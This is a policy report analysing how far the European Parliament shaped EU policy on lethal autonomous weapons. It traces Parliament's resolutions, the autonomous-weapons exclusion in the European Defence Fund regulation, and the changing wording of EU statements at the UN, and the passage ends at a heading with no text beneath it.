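# The European Parliament's influence on EU policy on autonomous weapons

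## What Parliament asked for and what powers it has

The European Parliament is the directly elected assembly of the European Union (EU). Since 2014 its members have called several times for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners call them killer robots. Parliament cannot impose such a ban, because the governments of the 27 member states decide the EU's foreign policy and Parliament's calls do not bind them. The question for this report is whether the calls changed EU policy anyway.

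An ordinary armed drone has a remote pilot who watches a video feed and decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar, and strikes when it finds a match, without a person approving that particular strike. Many systems are hard to classify. Some ship-mounted guns, for instance, detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Parliament's own definition depends on whether there is *meaningful human control*, meaning that a person has real control over selecting and attacking targets.

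Parliament's Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) drafts defence reports for all MEPs to vote on, questions officials and scrutinises EU defence programmes. For most of the period since 2014 it was only a subcommittee of the Foreign Affairs Committee, so it may not have been behind every call for a ban.

### Foreign policy and spending

Parliament's main tool on foreign policy is the *non-legislative resolution*, a text in which a majority of members expresses a view or makes a request. The EU treaties require the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, to consult Parliament and take its views into account, but they give Parliament no vote on foreign policy decisions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, makes those decisions.

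Parliament wanted the Council to adopt a *common position*, a shared EU stance on a foreign policy question. This requires unanimity, so a single government can block it by voting against. A hesitant government may instead abstain and declare that it will not apply the decision, which lets the others go ahead. They cannot go ahead if the governments abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the member states with at least a third of the EU's population. In practice, a common position can go no further than the most reluctant government will allow, and one strong enough to ban a weapon needs the consent of any member state that might want to build it.

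Members of Parliament have long disliked the unanimity rule. In the European Parliament's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026), its yearly defence report, they deplored Hungary's "continued obstruction" of the European Peace Facility, a fund for military aid to Ukraine and other partners. They also repeated their call for qualified majority voting in foreign policy, except on executive military mandates. National leaders would have to agree to that change unanimously.

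Parliament has the same power as the Council over most EU spending laws. The European Commission proposes a law, which takes effect only if Parliament and the Council approve the same text. They usually agree on that text in closed negotiations called trilogues. The Council can normally approve a law by qualified majority, so no single government can veto it. Parliament and the Council followed this procedure when they adopted the April 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund (EDF), the EU budget programme for joint defence research and development. Parliament can withhold approval of such a law until it gets a clause it wants.

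This leverage depends on the legal basis of each programme. The EU's loan scheme for joint arms purchases, worth up to 150 billion euros, is based on a treaty article that lets the Council act without Parliament. Parliament repeated its regret at that choice in the same January 2026 report. Rules on EU money also do not apply to national budgets, so a condition attached to the EDF does not stop a government from paying for an autonomous weapon itself. Members put EU defence spending at an estimated 381 billion euros for 2025.

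### The resolutions from 2014 to 2026

Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons on 27 February 2014, in a resolution on the use of armed drones. The call covered development, production and use, according to *European parliament for killer robot ban*, an article by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. On 5 July 2018, Parliament adopted recommendations for the coming session of the UN General Assembly by 390 votes to 103, with 110 abstentions. Members asked for urgent talks on banning "weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force" and for a common position, according to *Parliamentary actions in Europe*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

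Two months later, on 12 September, the European Parliament passed its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which dealt only with that subject, by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Parliament wanted a common position in place before November 2018, when the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, were due to meet. It defined lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapons "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual ...". It considered these to range from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide "whom, when and where to fight".

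Despite the large majority, members disagreed about what counts as a LAWS. A week earlier, Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018) had proposed a different text for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*. They counted a weapon as autonomous only if its designers had made it able to modify its own logic, disregard its original tasking and change its rules of engagement. Few weapons that anyone would want to field meet that definition. The EPP members asked for a common position but not for a ban or a limit on funding, and they warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could cost Europe its technological edge. The EPP then signed the much stronger joint resolution, so some of the 566 votes probably came from members who had preferred a much weaker text.

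The next vote, on the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* resolution of 20 January 2021, was closer. The resolution passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, so 53 per cent of those taking part supported it. The vote is a poor measure of opinion on weapons because the resolution also covered facial recognition, social scoring, courts, health care and transport, and a member could have voted against it over any of these. The July 2018 recommendations also covered many subjects. Of the texts from 2018 on that called for a ban, only the September 2018 resolution had a vote that measures members' views on autonomous weapons alone.

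Parliament also votes every year on a report on the common security and defence policy, the EU's framework for joint missions and defence cooperation. It adopted the report for 2022 by 459 votes to 93, with 85 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to step up its efforts*. The report for 2023 passed by 350 to 91, with 96 abstentions, and the report for 2024 by 399 to 198, with 71 abstentions. Parliament adopted the report for 2025 on 21 January 2026 by 395 to 197, with 70 abstentions. This latest report has 88 paragraphs, none of which mentions lethal autonomous weapons. In it, Parliament regretted the weakening of arms control but asked for a stronger EU role mainly on weapons of mass destruction. It also urged Europe's armed forces to learn from Ukraine's experience with "unmanned and autonomous systems".

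A day later, members of the European Parliament adopted *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), a text of 327 paragraphs shaped by the war in Ukraine, where, according to members, drones have caused more casualties than any other weapon. The term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" appears once, in the preamble, in a reference to UN recommendations. The preamble cites half a dozen of Parliament's earlier resolutions, but not those of 2014, 2018 or 2021.

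Parliament adopted its most recent text on AI in general on 12 November 2026, by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. It concerns AI in elections, lawmaking and public administration. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) does not mention weapons. It does report a call for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, but this is too general to count as a renewed call for a ban on LAWS.

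### Three demands and their wording

Parliament has made three main demands: that the member states adopt a common position, that the EU work for talks on a binding international ban, and that no EU money go to autonomous weapons. The Greens/EFA group listed all three in one sentence of *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), published on the eve of the September 2018 vote. The table traces the demands through Parliament's official summaries of the 2018 and 2021 resolutions and the full text of the 2026 drones resolution.

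| | September 2018 | January 2021 | January 2026 (drones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common position | Wanted before November 2018 | Earlier call recalled; EU-wide strategy added | Absent |
| Binding ban | Yes | Yes, beside conditions for lawful use | Absent |
| No EU money | Parliament ready to insist on it | Absent | Absent; EDF support wanted for AI autonomy |
| Human control | Over selecting and attacking targets | Power to correct, halt or disable | Human in the loop for lethal force |

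In 2018, members of the European Parliament wanted the common position "as a matter of urgency", and they wanted it to secure human control "including during deployment", as quoted in Conn (2018), *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*. They also wanted the international talks to produce a "legally binding instrument". Campaigners immediately took up that phrase in Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*.

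In its funding demand, Parliament announced how it meant to use its own vote, rather than asking others to act as it had with the common position and the ban. Members recalled the stance Parliament had taken in March 2018 on a forerunner of the EDF and said they were willing to take a similar one on the EDF itself.

The 2021 resolution contains passages that are hard to reconcile. In one, the European Parliament insisted on an EU-wide strategy against LAWS and "a ban on so-called 'killer robots'". In the next, it held that such systems should "be used as a last resort" and are lawful only under "strict human control". The second passage makes no sense under the 2018 definition, because a weapon under strict human control is not a LAWS. The passages are consistent only if LAWS now covers a wider class of weapons, including some that people can control. Parliament would then be asking for something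 close to what diplomats call a *two-tier approach*, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Even so, "last resort" is an odd phrase in a text that calls for a ban, because it implies that using the weapon is sometimes acceptable.

The Legal Affairs Committee had already used the phrase in a statement of 10 December 2020, reported in the defence publisher Janes' *No human out of the loop for autonomous weapons*, so it was not a late compromise in the full Parliament. After the January vote, Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* stressed the prohibition instead. Both reports were accurate, and a government citing Parliament could likewise have chosen whichever passage suited it.

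In 2021 Parliament also changed what it meant by human control, asking that a human should at all times have "the means to correct, halt or disable" an AI system if it behaves unexpectedly or comes under attack. An operator who can stop a weapon has less control than one who chooses its targets. The new wording is close to the EPP's motion of September 2018, in which Gahler and colleagues called control meaningful if the operator could change the system's tasks or end an engagement.

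By January 2026, Parliament had dropped its calls for the common position, the ban and the bar on funding from its two main defence texts. It kept a demand for human control in one of them, the drones resolution, and worded it more strictly than in 2021, asking member states to apply "a human-in-the-loop principle to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force". It also warned of fully autonomous swarms and targeted assassinations, but as threats that emergency planners should prepare for.

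The same resolution repeatedly encourages autonomy. Members wanted the EDF to pay for research clusters on "AI autonomy". They recalled a Ukrainian operation in which drones could "autonomously identify and engage military targets", and in the same paragraph urged the EDF to keep supporting AI for the autonomous operation and navigation of drones. They also wanted drone operators to train in "autonomous targeting". None of this strictly contradicts the human-in-the-loop principle, since a drone can fly itself and find a target while a person still decides whether to fire. But the software that finds the target performs most of the functions of an autonomous weapon, and removing the person afterwards takes little further engineering.

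Two other passages are probably less worrying than their wording suggests. Members recommended drone strike teams "with autonomous decision cycles". They most likely meant small human teams that need not wait for headquarters, since the preceding paragraph praises Ukrainian units under platoon-level control. Members also wanted drone funding to depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. Taken literally, this would prevent any exclusion on ethical grounds, but the heading above the passage mentions environmental, social and governance (ESG) conditions, which suggests that members had investment criteria in mind.

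Parliament has not repudiated the 2018 resolution, so it has not necessarily withdrawn the demands it later dropped. It may have seen no need for a new funding demand because the 2021 EDF regulation has its own clause on autonomous weapons. A similar explanation would not account for dropping the common position or the ban, since the EU had no binding treaty to cite in January 2026.

### Who wrote the texts

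The demands came from Parliament's political groups rather than from SEDE. Greens/EFA contributed a passage on armed robots to the July 2018 recommendations. Six groups tabled the September 2018 resolution: the EPP, the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal ALDE, Greens/EFA, the left-wing GUE/NGL and the Eurosceptic EFDD. They did so to wind up a debate on a statement by the High Representative, a procedure that requires no committee report. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, lists several separate motions behind the resolution. Greens/EFA initiated it and, by their own account, had pressed the other groups for months.

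The Legal Affairs Committee led on the 2021 resolution, and Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, drafted it as rapporteur. The procedure file, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* (2021), lists opinions from the committees on foreign affairs, the internal market, transport and civil liberties, but none from SEDE. Urmas Paet, an Estonian liberal, drafted the Foreign Affairs opinion. The cover of the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) names Foreign Affairs as an associated committee, which gave it a stronger say than the other three. SEDE was then a subcommittee of Foreign Affairs, so any contribution from SEDE would have had to pass through that committee. Some left-wing members of SEDE commissioned a study of AI in EU defence planning for their political group, not for the committee, and it appeared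 five days before the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Report by The Left on impact and threats of artificial intelligence* (2021).

The Foreign Affairs Committee also wrote the yearly defence reports for 2023, with Sven Mikser as rapporteur, and 2024, with Nicolás Pascual de la Parte. SEDE, by then a full committee, wrote both defence texts of January 2026. Neither text contains any of the three demands, and only the drones resolution calls for human control over lethal force. The demands came from the political groups, especially Greens/EFA, and from the Legal Affairs Committee.

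### Three tests of influence

If EU policy changed after a resolution, the resolution may still have had nothing to do with it. A claim that Parliament shaped EU policy on autonomous weapons should pass three tests:

1. EU policy moved towards what Parliament had requested. A principle that the EU already held does not count.
2. Documents show a route from Parliament to the change, such as an amendment that survived a trilogue or an official's account of acting on a resolution.
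3. No other cause explains the change as well. The obvious rivals are the governments' own preferences, campaigners who lobbied national capitals, and the talks in Geneva.

The September 2018 resolution shows how easy it is to mistake who influenced whom. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, reports in *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* that Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, set out the EU's position to Parliament on 11 September, and that the resolution of the following day "reflected" it. On this account, the diplomats influenced Parliament.

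The speech itself is an unlikely source of the three demands, because Greens/EFA had published them on the day of the debate as the content of a resolution that already had majority support. But the EPP's motion of 5 September cites EU statements made in Geneva in November 2017 and April 2018, so members knew the diplomats' position when they drafted. The overlap is also partial, since the EEAS list of Mogherini's points includes human decisions on the use of lethal force but not a ban. Later EU statements that humans must decide on lethal force are weak evidence of Parliament's influence, because the diplomats already held that view. A move towards a ban, or a bar on EU money, would be much better evidence.

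## Evidence from EU funding law

Parliament's best claim to have changed EU policy on autonomous weapons is Article 10(6) of the 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund (EDF), which bars the fund from paying to develop certain lethal autonomous weapons. Unlike Parliament's resolutions, it is binding. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the regulation the first legally binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek is a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament and wrote in a personal capacity for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons.

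### How the clause changed

The Commission's June 2018 proposal for the fund mentioned autonomous weapons only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but creates no obligations of its own. According to the recital, funding for weapons designed to kill "without any human control over the engagement decisions" should depend on developments in international law. No treaty banned such weapons, so the fund could have paid for them.

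Parliament wanted an outright exclusion in the articles of the law. It adopted its amendments on 12 December 2018 by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a partial deal on the night of 19 February 2019. The table compares the Commission's recital, the amendment tabled by Greens/EFA members, and the final law.

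| | Commission, June 2018 | Greens/EFA amendment, 2018 | Final law, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the law | Recital | Article | Article |
| Effect | Funding depends on international law | No funding | No funding |
| Level of control | "without any human control" | "without meaningful human control" | "without the possibility for meaningful human control" |
| Control over what | Engagement decisions | Selecting and attacking individual targets | Selection and engagement decisions |
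| Targets | Any lethal strike | Any individual target | "strikes against humans" |
| Parts and software | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Exceptions | None | None | Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures |

The final law is much stricter than the Commission's recital because it rules out funding regardless of what happens in international law. Token human control is also not enough to avoid the ban. But the law is narrower than the amendment in four ways.

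The most important words in the final law are "the possibility for", because they mean that evaluators ask whether a person could control the weapon, rather than whether a person really does, as the amendment would have required. A weapon with one setting that waits for approval and another that attacks by itself offers the possibility of control, so the fund can arguably pay for it even if an army intends to use only the second setting.

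The limit to "strikes against humans" leaves out weapons that attack only objects, such as unattended radars. It is less clear whether it also leaves out weapons that attack crewed tanks or aircraft. Destroying an occupied tank would most naturally count as a strike against humans, but a manufacturer could argue that the weapon's target is the vehicle.

The exception for countermeasures covers systems such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Parliament gave up little by accepting it, since its resolution of September 2018 had already excluded autonomous anti-air systems from its definition of autonomous weapons. Santopinto (2024), in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, points out that such systems can also hit crewed aircraft. Russia has reportedly fired its S-300 air defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. A company could therefore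 use EU money to develop a weapon as a defensive system, and its buyers could use it for other purposes.

The last change concerns components. The amendment would have barred funding for any project that contributed "directly or indirectly" to an autonomous weapon, including through software and dual-use technology. The final law bars only projects "for the development of" the weapons themselves. A project on software that recognises vehicles in drone footage would probably have been ineligible under the amendment, but it can qualify under the final law if the applicants do not propose to build an autonomous weapon with it.

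All these changes were made within a few months. Parliament approved the text on 18 April 2019, by 328 votes to 231 with 19 abstentions. As summarised in the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027* (2019), that text already had the final wording in substance, so the two sides almost certainly settled it in the trilogue. It did not change in substance during two more years of talks, which were mostly about the budget.

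### Who put it there

The amendment came from Reinhard Bütikofer, the German defence spokesperson of Greens/EFA, and appears in Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Reinhard BÜTIKOFER related to 2018/0254(COD)*. He apparently tabled it in the Industry Committee, which led on the law. Bodil Valero, a Swedish member of the same group, tabled an identical text in the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Bodil VALERO related to 2018/0254(COD)*. Both amendments described the weapons in the exact words of the definition in Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018. Turek gives this wording as the first version of Parliament's amendment.

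Members of other groups made similar proposals. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch liberal, proposed that the fund "will not finance" autonomous weapons that lack human control over selecting and engaging targets. Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Marietje SCHAAKE related to 2018/0254(COD)* (2018) dates the proposal to 14 September, two days after the resolution. Parltrack's *Activities of Edouard MARTIN related to 2018/0254(COD)* shows that Martin, who followed the law for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), wanted no funding until a binding convention prohibited such weapons. After that, the general rule against funding illegal weapons would have applied. Schaake and Martin wrote their proposals as recitals, while Greens/EFA put theirs in an article, which would bind the Commission.

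On the morning after the trilogue, Greens/EFA claimed credit in *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, saying it had "managed to exclude" killer robots during the night's negotiations. The claim is fair about the origin of the text, but a small group could not have carried the clause through Parliament and a trilogue alone. The lead negotiator was Zdzisław Krasnodębski, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group. According to Agence Europe's *Partial European Parliament/Council political agreement on future European Defence Fund*, the EPP and the liberals reportedly backed his approach to the deal, while S&D and Greens/EFA opposed it.

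Valero and Bütikofer, who wrote the clause, disliked the law that contains it. Valero had asked Parliament to reject the whole fund, and Bütikofer called the February deal a scandal. Greens/EFA complained that the fund could now pay for weapons of mass destruction, white phosphorus and depleted uranium ammunition. All of these were on Bütikofer's original list of exclusions, along with autonomous weapons, which seem to be the only item on the list that the final law excludes by name.

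The September resolution may explain why this item survived when others did not. Six political groups, including the EPP, S&D and the liberals, had just signed a text against autonomous weapons, and a large majority had voted for it. Parliament's negotiators would have found it awkward to concede the point, even though the lead negotiator's own group, the ECR, was not among the six. Governments also had little to lose by accepting the exclusion, since few of them in 2019 had plans for a weapon that kills people without any possibility of human control. France, by contrast, has nuclear weapons and would not have accepted a rule that made its deterrent ineligible for EU money.

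The Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) played no visible part in this history. Its parent committee at the time, Foreign Affairs, gave an opinion on the law as an associated committee, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027* (2018). SEDE's members could table amendments in that committee, individually or for their political groups, but the amendments that matter came from the groups.

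The governments' votes are weak evidence that they wanted the exclusion anyway. All 27 voted for the regulation, and Turek thinks this shows a degree of agreement among them on autonomous weapons, but they were voting on a defence fund worth billions of euros, not on one paragraph. Agence Europe's account of the trilogue is more useful. A source told the agency that much of the discussion about unethical projects had concerned autonomous weapons, which suggests that the Council did not simply accept Parliament's proposal.

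Santopinto goes further, writing that Parliament imposed the word "meaningful" on governments that preferred "sufficient" human control. His only evidence for this preference is a statement by the High Representative in September 2020, a year and a half after the deal, so it does not prove what the Council wanted in the trilogue. The Council also may not have been responsible for every narrowing of the text. The EPP's motion of September 2018 had favoured a looser test of control, and EPP members had a say in Parliament's negotiating position.

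Even so, Parliament asked for this change, and its path from resolution to amendment to law is documented. The Commission had not proposed an exclusion, and neither Turek nor Santopinto credits the Council with one. Without Parliament, the regulation would probably have kept the recital.

### Could the fund pay for a loitering munition?

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a company applies for European Defence Fund (EDF) money to help develop one that recognises military vehicles by itself. The weapon shows the operator an image of the target and attacks after ten seconds unless the operator cancels the strike.

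The evaluators would first need to decide whether the munition is a lethal autonomous weapon. Santopinto reports that neither the Commission nor the Council had adopted a definition by 2024. The munition would count as one under the US Defense Department's definition, because it can attack without further human action. If the evaluators also accept that attacking an occupied vehicle is a strike against humans, the outcome depends on the ten-second veto.

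Turek reads the clause as making meaningful human control a legal test of whether a weapon is acceptable. On that reading, the Commission would have to check not only that a cancel button exists but also whether an operator can judge a target in ten seconds, how good the image is, and what happens if the enemy jams the link. Turek also notes that some governments that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks later accepted it in EU law as something officials can apply.

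Santopinto objects that the law requires only that human control be possible, not that a human make the decision to kill. A manufacturer can therefore use EU money to build a machine that is able to choose to kill, provided it adds a supervisor, who may watch without intervening. If the law required a human decision, EU money could not fund such a machine. In Santopinto's view, the rule restrains soldiers, who must switch the supervision on, more than it restrains industry.

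Santopinto is probably right about this munition, though his argument gives too little weight to the word "meaningful". An operator who has no time to understand the image does not have meaningful control in any ordinary sense, and an evaluator could reject the project for that reason. But the company could easily make meaningful control possible by lengthening the delay or adding a setting in which the munition waits for approval. Article 10(6) would then be unlikely to stop the project.

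The amendment would have been harder for the company to satisfy, because it required control over selecting targets as well as attacking them, and in this design the software selects the targets. If the same munition targeted incoming drones instead of vehicles, the company could rely on the exception for defensive countermeasures and would hardly need the veto.

### How the Commission applies it

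A project that is eligible under Article 10(6) must still pass an ethics review under Article 7, which starts with a self-assessment by the applicants. According to Turek, the Commission asks them in its guidelines which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the system supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep "meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process. The Commission then screens the proposals with the help of independent experts, and those that raise serious ethical issues get a fuller assessment. The Commission can write conditions into the funding agreement.

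These questions go further than the exclusion because they cover systems that only advise a human and apply to a system's whole life, including its use after development. An applicant whose system gives a human only a weak veto might therefore pass Article 10(6) and still face conditions. But the review depends heavily on what applicants choose to disclose, and outsiders can see very little of it.

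In *The European Defence Fund*, Brunet (2024) describes how the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a campaign network, asked the Commission in May 2024 for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects funded from the 2021 and 2022 calls. The Commission identified four documents, one of them already public, and refused to release the other three. ENAAT appealed, and in August the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered their release. Brunet found they were little more than lists of treaties and references. He worked on the campaign and opposes the fund as a whole, but the refusal and the reversal are on record.

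Few figures are available. In the 2021 call, the Commission received 142 proposals and chose 60, worth 1,166 million euros. Özlem Demirel, a member of The Left, asked whether the Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable. It replied in April 2024 that it had not rejected any proposal that had received conditional ethics approval. This reply does not cover proposals that failed the review outright. Companies may also avoid proposing weapons that the fund excludes, so the reply is consistent with a rule that deters them as well as with one that nobody enforces.

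The Commission also declined to name the experts. Some members had anticipated this problem in 2018. Martin wanted a public list of experts, an annual report from them and an ethics certificate for every project. Bütikofer wanted experts from civil society and a report to Parliament every six months. The February 2019 deal gave independent experts a role before funding starts, which Agence Europe described as close to Parliament's position. If Parliament had also won the reporting duties, it could now check how the Commission uses the clause.

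Members have had to rely on written questions instead. In reply to one about EPIIC, a €75 million project on fighter cockpits, the Commission said that pilots would always supervise all the crewed and uncrewed aircraft under their responsibility. Santopinto thinks supervision is enough to satisfy the law. The reply does not prove him right, because EPIIC develops cockpit equipment and not a weapon, but a commitment that pilots would approve each strike would have been stronger. In 2024, Santopinto found no information suggesting that EU money had paid for autonomous lethal technology.

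Article 10(6) does not cover national budgets, so a government could take a drone developed with EU money to fly and navigate by itself, and pay a company to add software that lets it attack. Governments also cooperate outside the fund. In 2023 the European Defence Agency, which answers to the Council, started a project on highly autonomous combat ground vehicles. The agency says a human will stay in the loop, but this is a voluntary commitment that Article 10(6) does not require.

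### Other laws, with and without Parliament

Parliament had tried to get a similar exclusion into the EDF's predecessor, a 500 million euro programme for 2019 and 2020. A European Parliament summary of its text lists "fully autonomous weapons capable of striking with the minimum of human control" among the things the programme could not support. The final law probably did not keep this exclusion in full. When members returned to the subject in September 2018, after the programme had become law, they cited their earlier negotiating position rather than the law.

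After 2021 the exclusion spread to other laws. Santopinto finds similar terms in two laws of 2023: EDIRPA, which supports joint arms purchases, and ASAP, which supports ammunition production. Parliament voted on both. By then the wording may have become a standard clause that officials copied from one law to the next, which would itself be a lasting effect of the 2018 amendment. The exclusion was a minor constraint on these programmes, since their main purpose was to replace stocks and make more shells and missiles quickly. Santopinto expected the same rule in the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), which Parliament and the Council adopted in December 2025.

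The EU's 2025 arms loan scheme, SAFE, would be the best comparison because Parliament had no vote on it. If the governments included the exclusion in SAFE without pressure from Parliament, they have adopted it as their own rule; otherwise, it still depends on Parliament's leverage. Turek and Santopinto both wrote a year before SAFE existed, so their studies cannot settle the question.

The EDF clause has survived a strong push for deregulation. In 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify defence rules, which included many changes to the EDF regulation. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) compares the three institutions' positions in February 2026. It contains changes to eligibility, award criteria and testing in Ukraine, but none of the institutions proposed changing Article 10(6). They seem not to have found the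 exclusion burdensome enough to remove, which fits Santopinto's view that it restricts little.

New EU defence funding may not carry the same exclusion for autonomous weapons. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has an exclusively civil focus, so it had no obvious need for a clause on weapons. In October 2025 the Council wanted to open one of the programme's investment schemes to companies working on defence technology. Its negotiating text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), set detailed limits on foreign ownership of those companies but did not exclude autonomous weapons. Parliament had a vote on this law too and could have asked for an exclusion.

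SEDE now has a more direct chance to act. In June 2026, it and the Industry Committee jointly adopted Parliament's position on AGILE, a programme for rapid defence innovation in fields including AI and robotics (European Parliament, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme*, 2026). It is unclear whether AGILE will carry the exclusion. If it does not, SEDE will share the responsibility, which it did not for the EDF.

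The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, shows that a vote in Parliament alone is not enough. Parliament and the Council negotiated it as equals and agreed on it in December 2023, yet it does not apply to military AI. The Commission's first draft did not regulate weapons, and according to Santopinto the Council made sure that the final law explicitly excluded military uses. Several governments, including France's, also wanted to limit the restrictions that Parliament sought on AI more generally. Military AI was excluded partly because the EU has no formal competence over it. In the EDF, Parliament was deciding how the EU spends its own money, whereas a military chapter in the AI Act would have regulated what national armies may use.

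## Evidence from the Council and the EU's statements at the UN

Parliament had a vote on the European Defence Fund (EDF), but it has none on what EU diplomats say at the United Nations. It wanted them to press for a binding ban on the basis of a common position adopted by the Council. Since 2024, the diplomats have moved partway towards Parliament's position by supporting the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. But their wording is closer to that of the Geneva talks than to Parliament's, and they did not ask for a binding treaty in their main statements of 2024 and 2025.

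### The missing common position

The Council does not appear to have adopted a common position on autonomous weapons by December 2026, eight years after Parliament's deadline. Parliament was still recalling its request in January 2021. Since then, EU diplomats have set out the EU's views on autonomous weapons without citing any Council decision, though they do cite EU documents on related subjects. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2025) is a speech given on 23 October 2025 to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It refers to the EU's 2018 strategy against illicit firearms and its guidelines on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), but mentions no EU decision on autonomous weapons.

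The governments' conduct also suggests that the Council has not committed them to work for a binding ban, as Parliament wanted. The EU treaties require member states to keep their national policies in line with positions the Council has adopted. The 27 governments have split in a UN vote on autonomous weapons, and only about half of them signed a 2025 statement in favour of negotiations. A vague common position might have allowed these differences, but a commitment to work for a ban hardly could have.

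The EU did have an agreed line, which the EEAS called "clear and strong" when it summarised High Representative Federica Mogherini's speech to Parliament in September 2018. Besides human decisions on lethal force, the line had three parts:

- International humanitarian law and human rights law apply to all weapons.
- The CCW, the UN weapons treaty, is the right framework for rules on autonomous weapons.
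- Such rules should not hamper civilian research.

Mogherini also planned to raise the subject with EU defence ministers and to keep consulting a panel of technology experts she had convened that June. Parliament called for a common position the day after her speech, so most members evidently thought the existing line was not enough.

An agreed line has less force than a common position. EU diplomats normally clear a statement with all 27 governments before delivering it, so the wording is a compromise. But the governments can change the line from one meeting to the next, and it does not bind them in their own votes and speeches.

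### How the EU's wording changed

According to Santopinto, the High Representative spoke of "sufficient" human control in September 2020. In the EEAS's *CCW Conference 2024* (2024), a statement to the CCW's member countries, the EU wanted "appropriate levels of human control" and supported the two-tier approach. The EU changed the wording again in its October 2025 speech and kept the new version in a working paper it submitted to the CCW that November (European Union, 2025). The EEAS's *Conference on Disarmament* (2026), a speech of 11 August 2026, covers military AI in general.

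| | Human control | Prohibition | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, September 2018 | "meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking targets | Ban on all LAWS | Yes |
| Mogherini, September 2018 | Humans decide on lethal force and control the weapons | Rules to define "prohibited aspects" | No call for one |
| EU, November 2024 | "appropriate levels of human control" | Two-tier approach | No call for one |
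| EU, October 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Two-tier approach, for "possible prohibition and regulation" | An instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
| EU, November 2025 | As in October | Two-tier approach | No call for one |
| EU, August 2026 | "Human judgment and human control over the use of force" at all times | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The EU's position came closest to Parliament's on prohibition. The EEAS had already written, in its summary of Mogherini's speech, that regulation should define what was prohibited. The EU's later support for the two-tier approach was more specific, but it came when Parliament was losing interest. By January 2026 EU diplomats were saying more about prohibiting autonomous weapons than Parliament was in its own defence texts.

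The two-tier approach would still prohibit much less than Parliament wanted in 2018. Parliament's ban covered every weapon without meaningful human control, while the draft under discussion in Geneva prohibited only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the prohibitions would mainly spell out existing law and perhaps stop states from acquiring them. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the January 2026 draft also made an exception, letting states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for work on countermeasures. Some observers at the meeting were concerned about this loophole, and one argued for removing the paragraph. Some also wanted a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

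The EU did not adopt Parliament's test for human control. None of its statements in the table contains the phrase "meaningful human control", although the same governments had accepted it in the 2021 EDF regulation, which needed Parliament's approval. Parliament had no vote on the UN statements, so the difference fits the view that its influence depends on its formal powers. But EU diplomats also need words that other countries will accept, and the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the US Defense Department used in a 2012 directive. The EU's 2024 wording is very similar to that phrase.

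The adjective used to describe human control affects what armed forces may do. Under a "context-appropriate" standard, a ship's crew could leave almost everything to a gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea, while the operator of a drone searching for vehicles in a city would have to check each target. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets a government argue that its own context calls for very little control. "Meaningful" is also vague, but it implies a minimum that applies everywhere.

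The EU also wants humans to retain control "over LAWS". Its diplomats must therefore be using the term more broadly than Parliament did in 2018. Parliament itself seems to have used it more broadly in 2021.

The August 2026 wording is weak evidence of a tougher EU line on autonomous weapons. It sounds stricter than the rest because it requires human judgment and control at all times, but the EU used it in a debate on new types of weapons of mass destruction and transparency in armaments. In the same speech, the EU praised AI for making military operations faster and more precise.

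### Did the wording come from Geneva?

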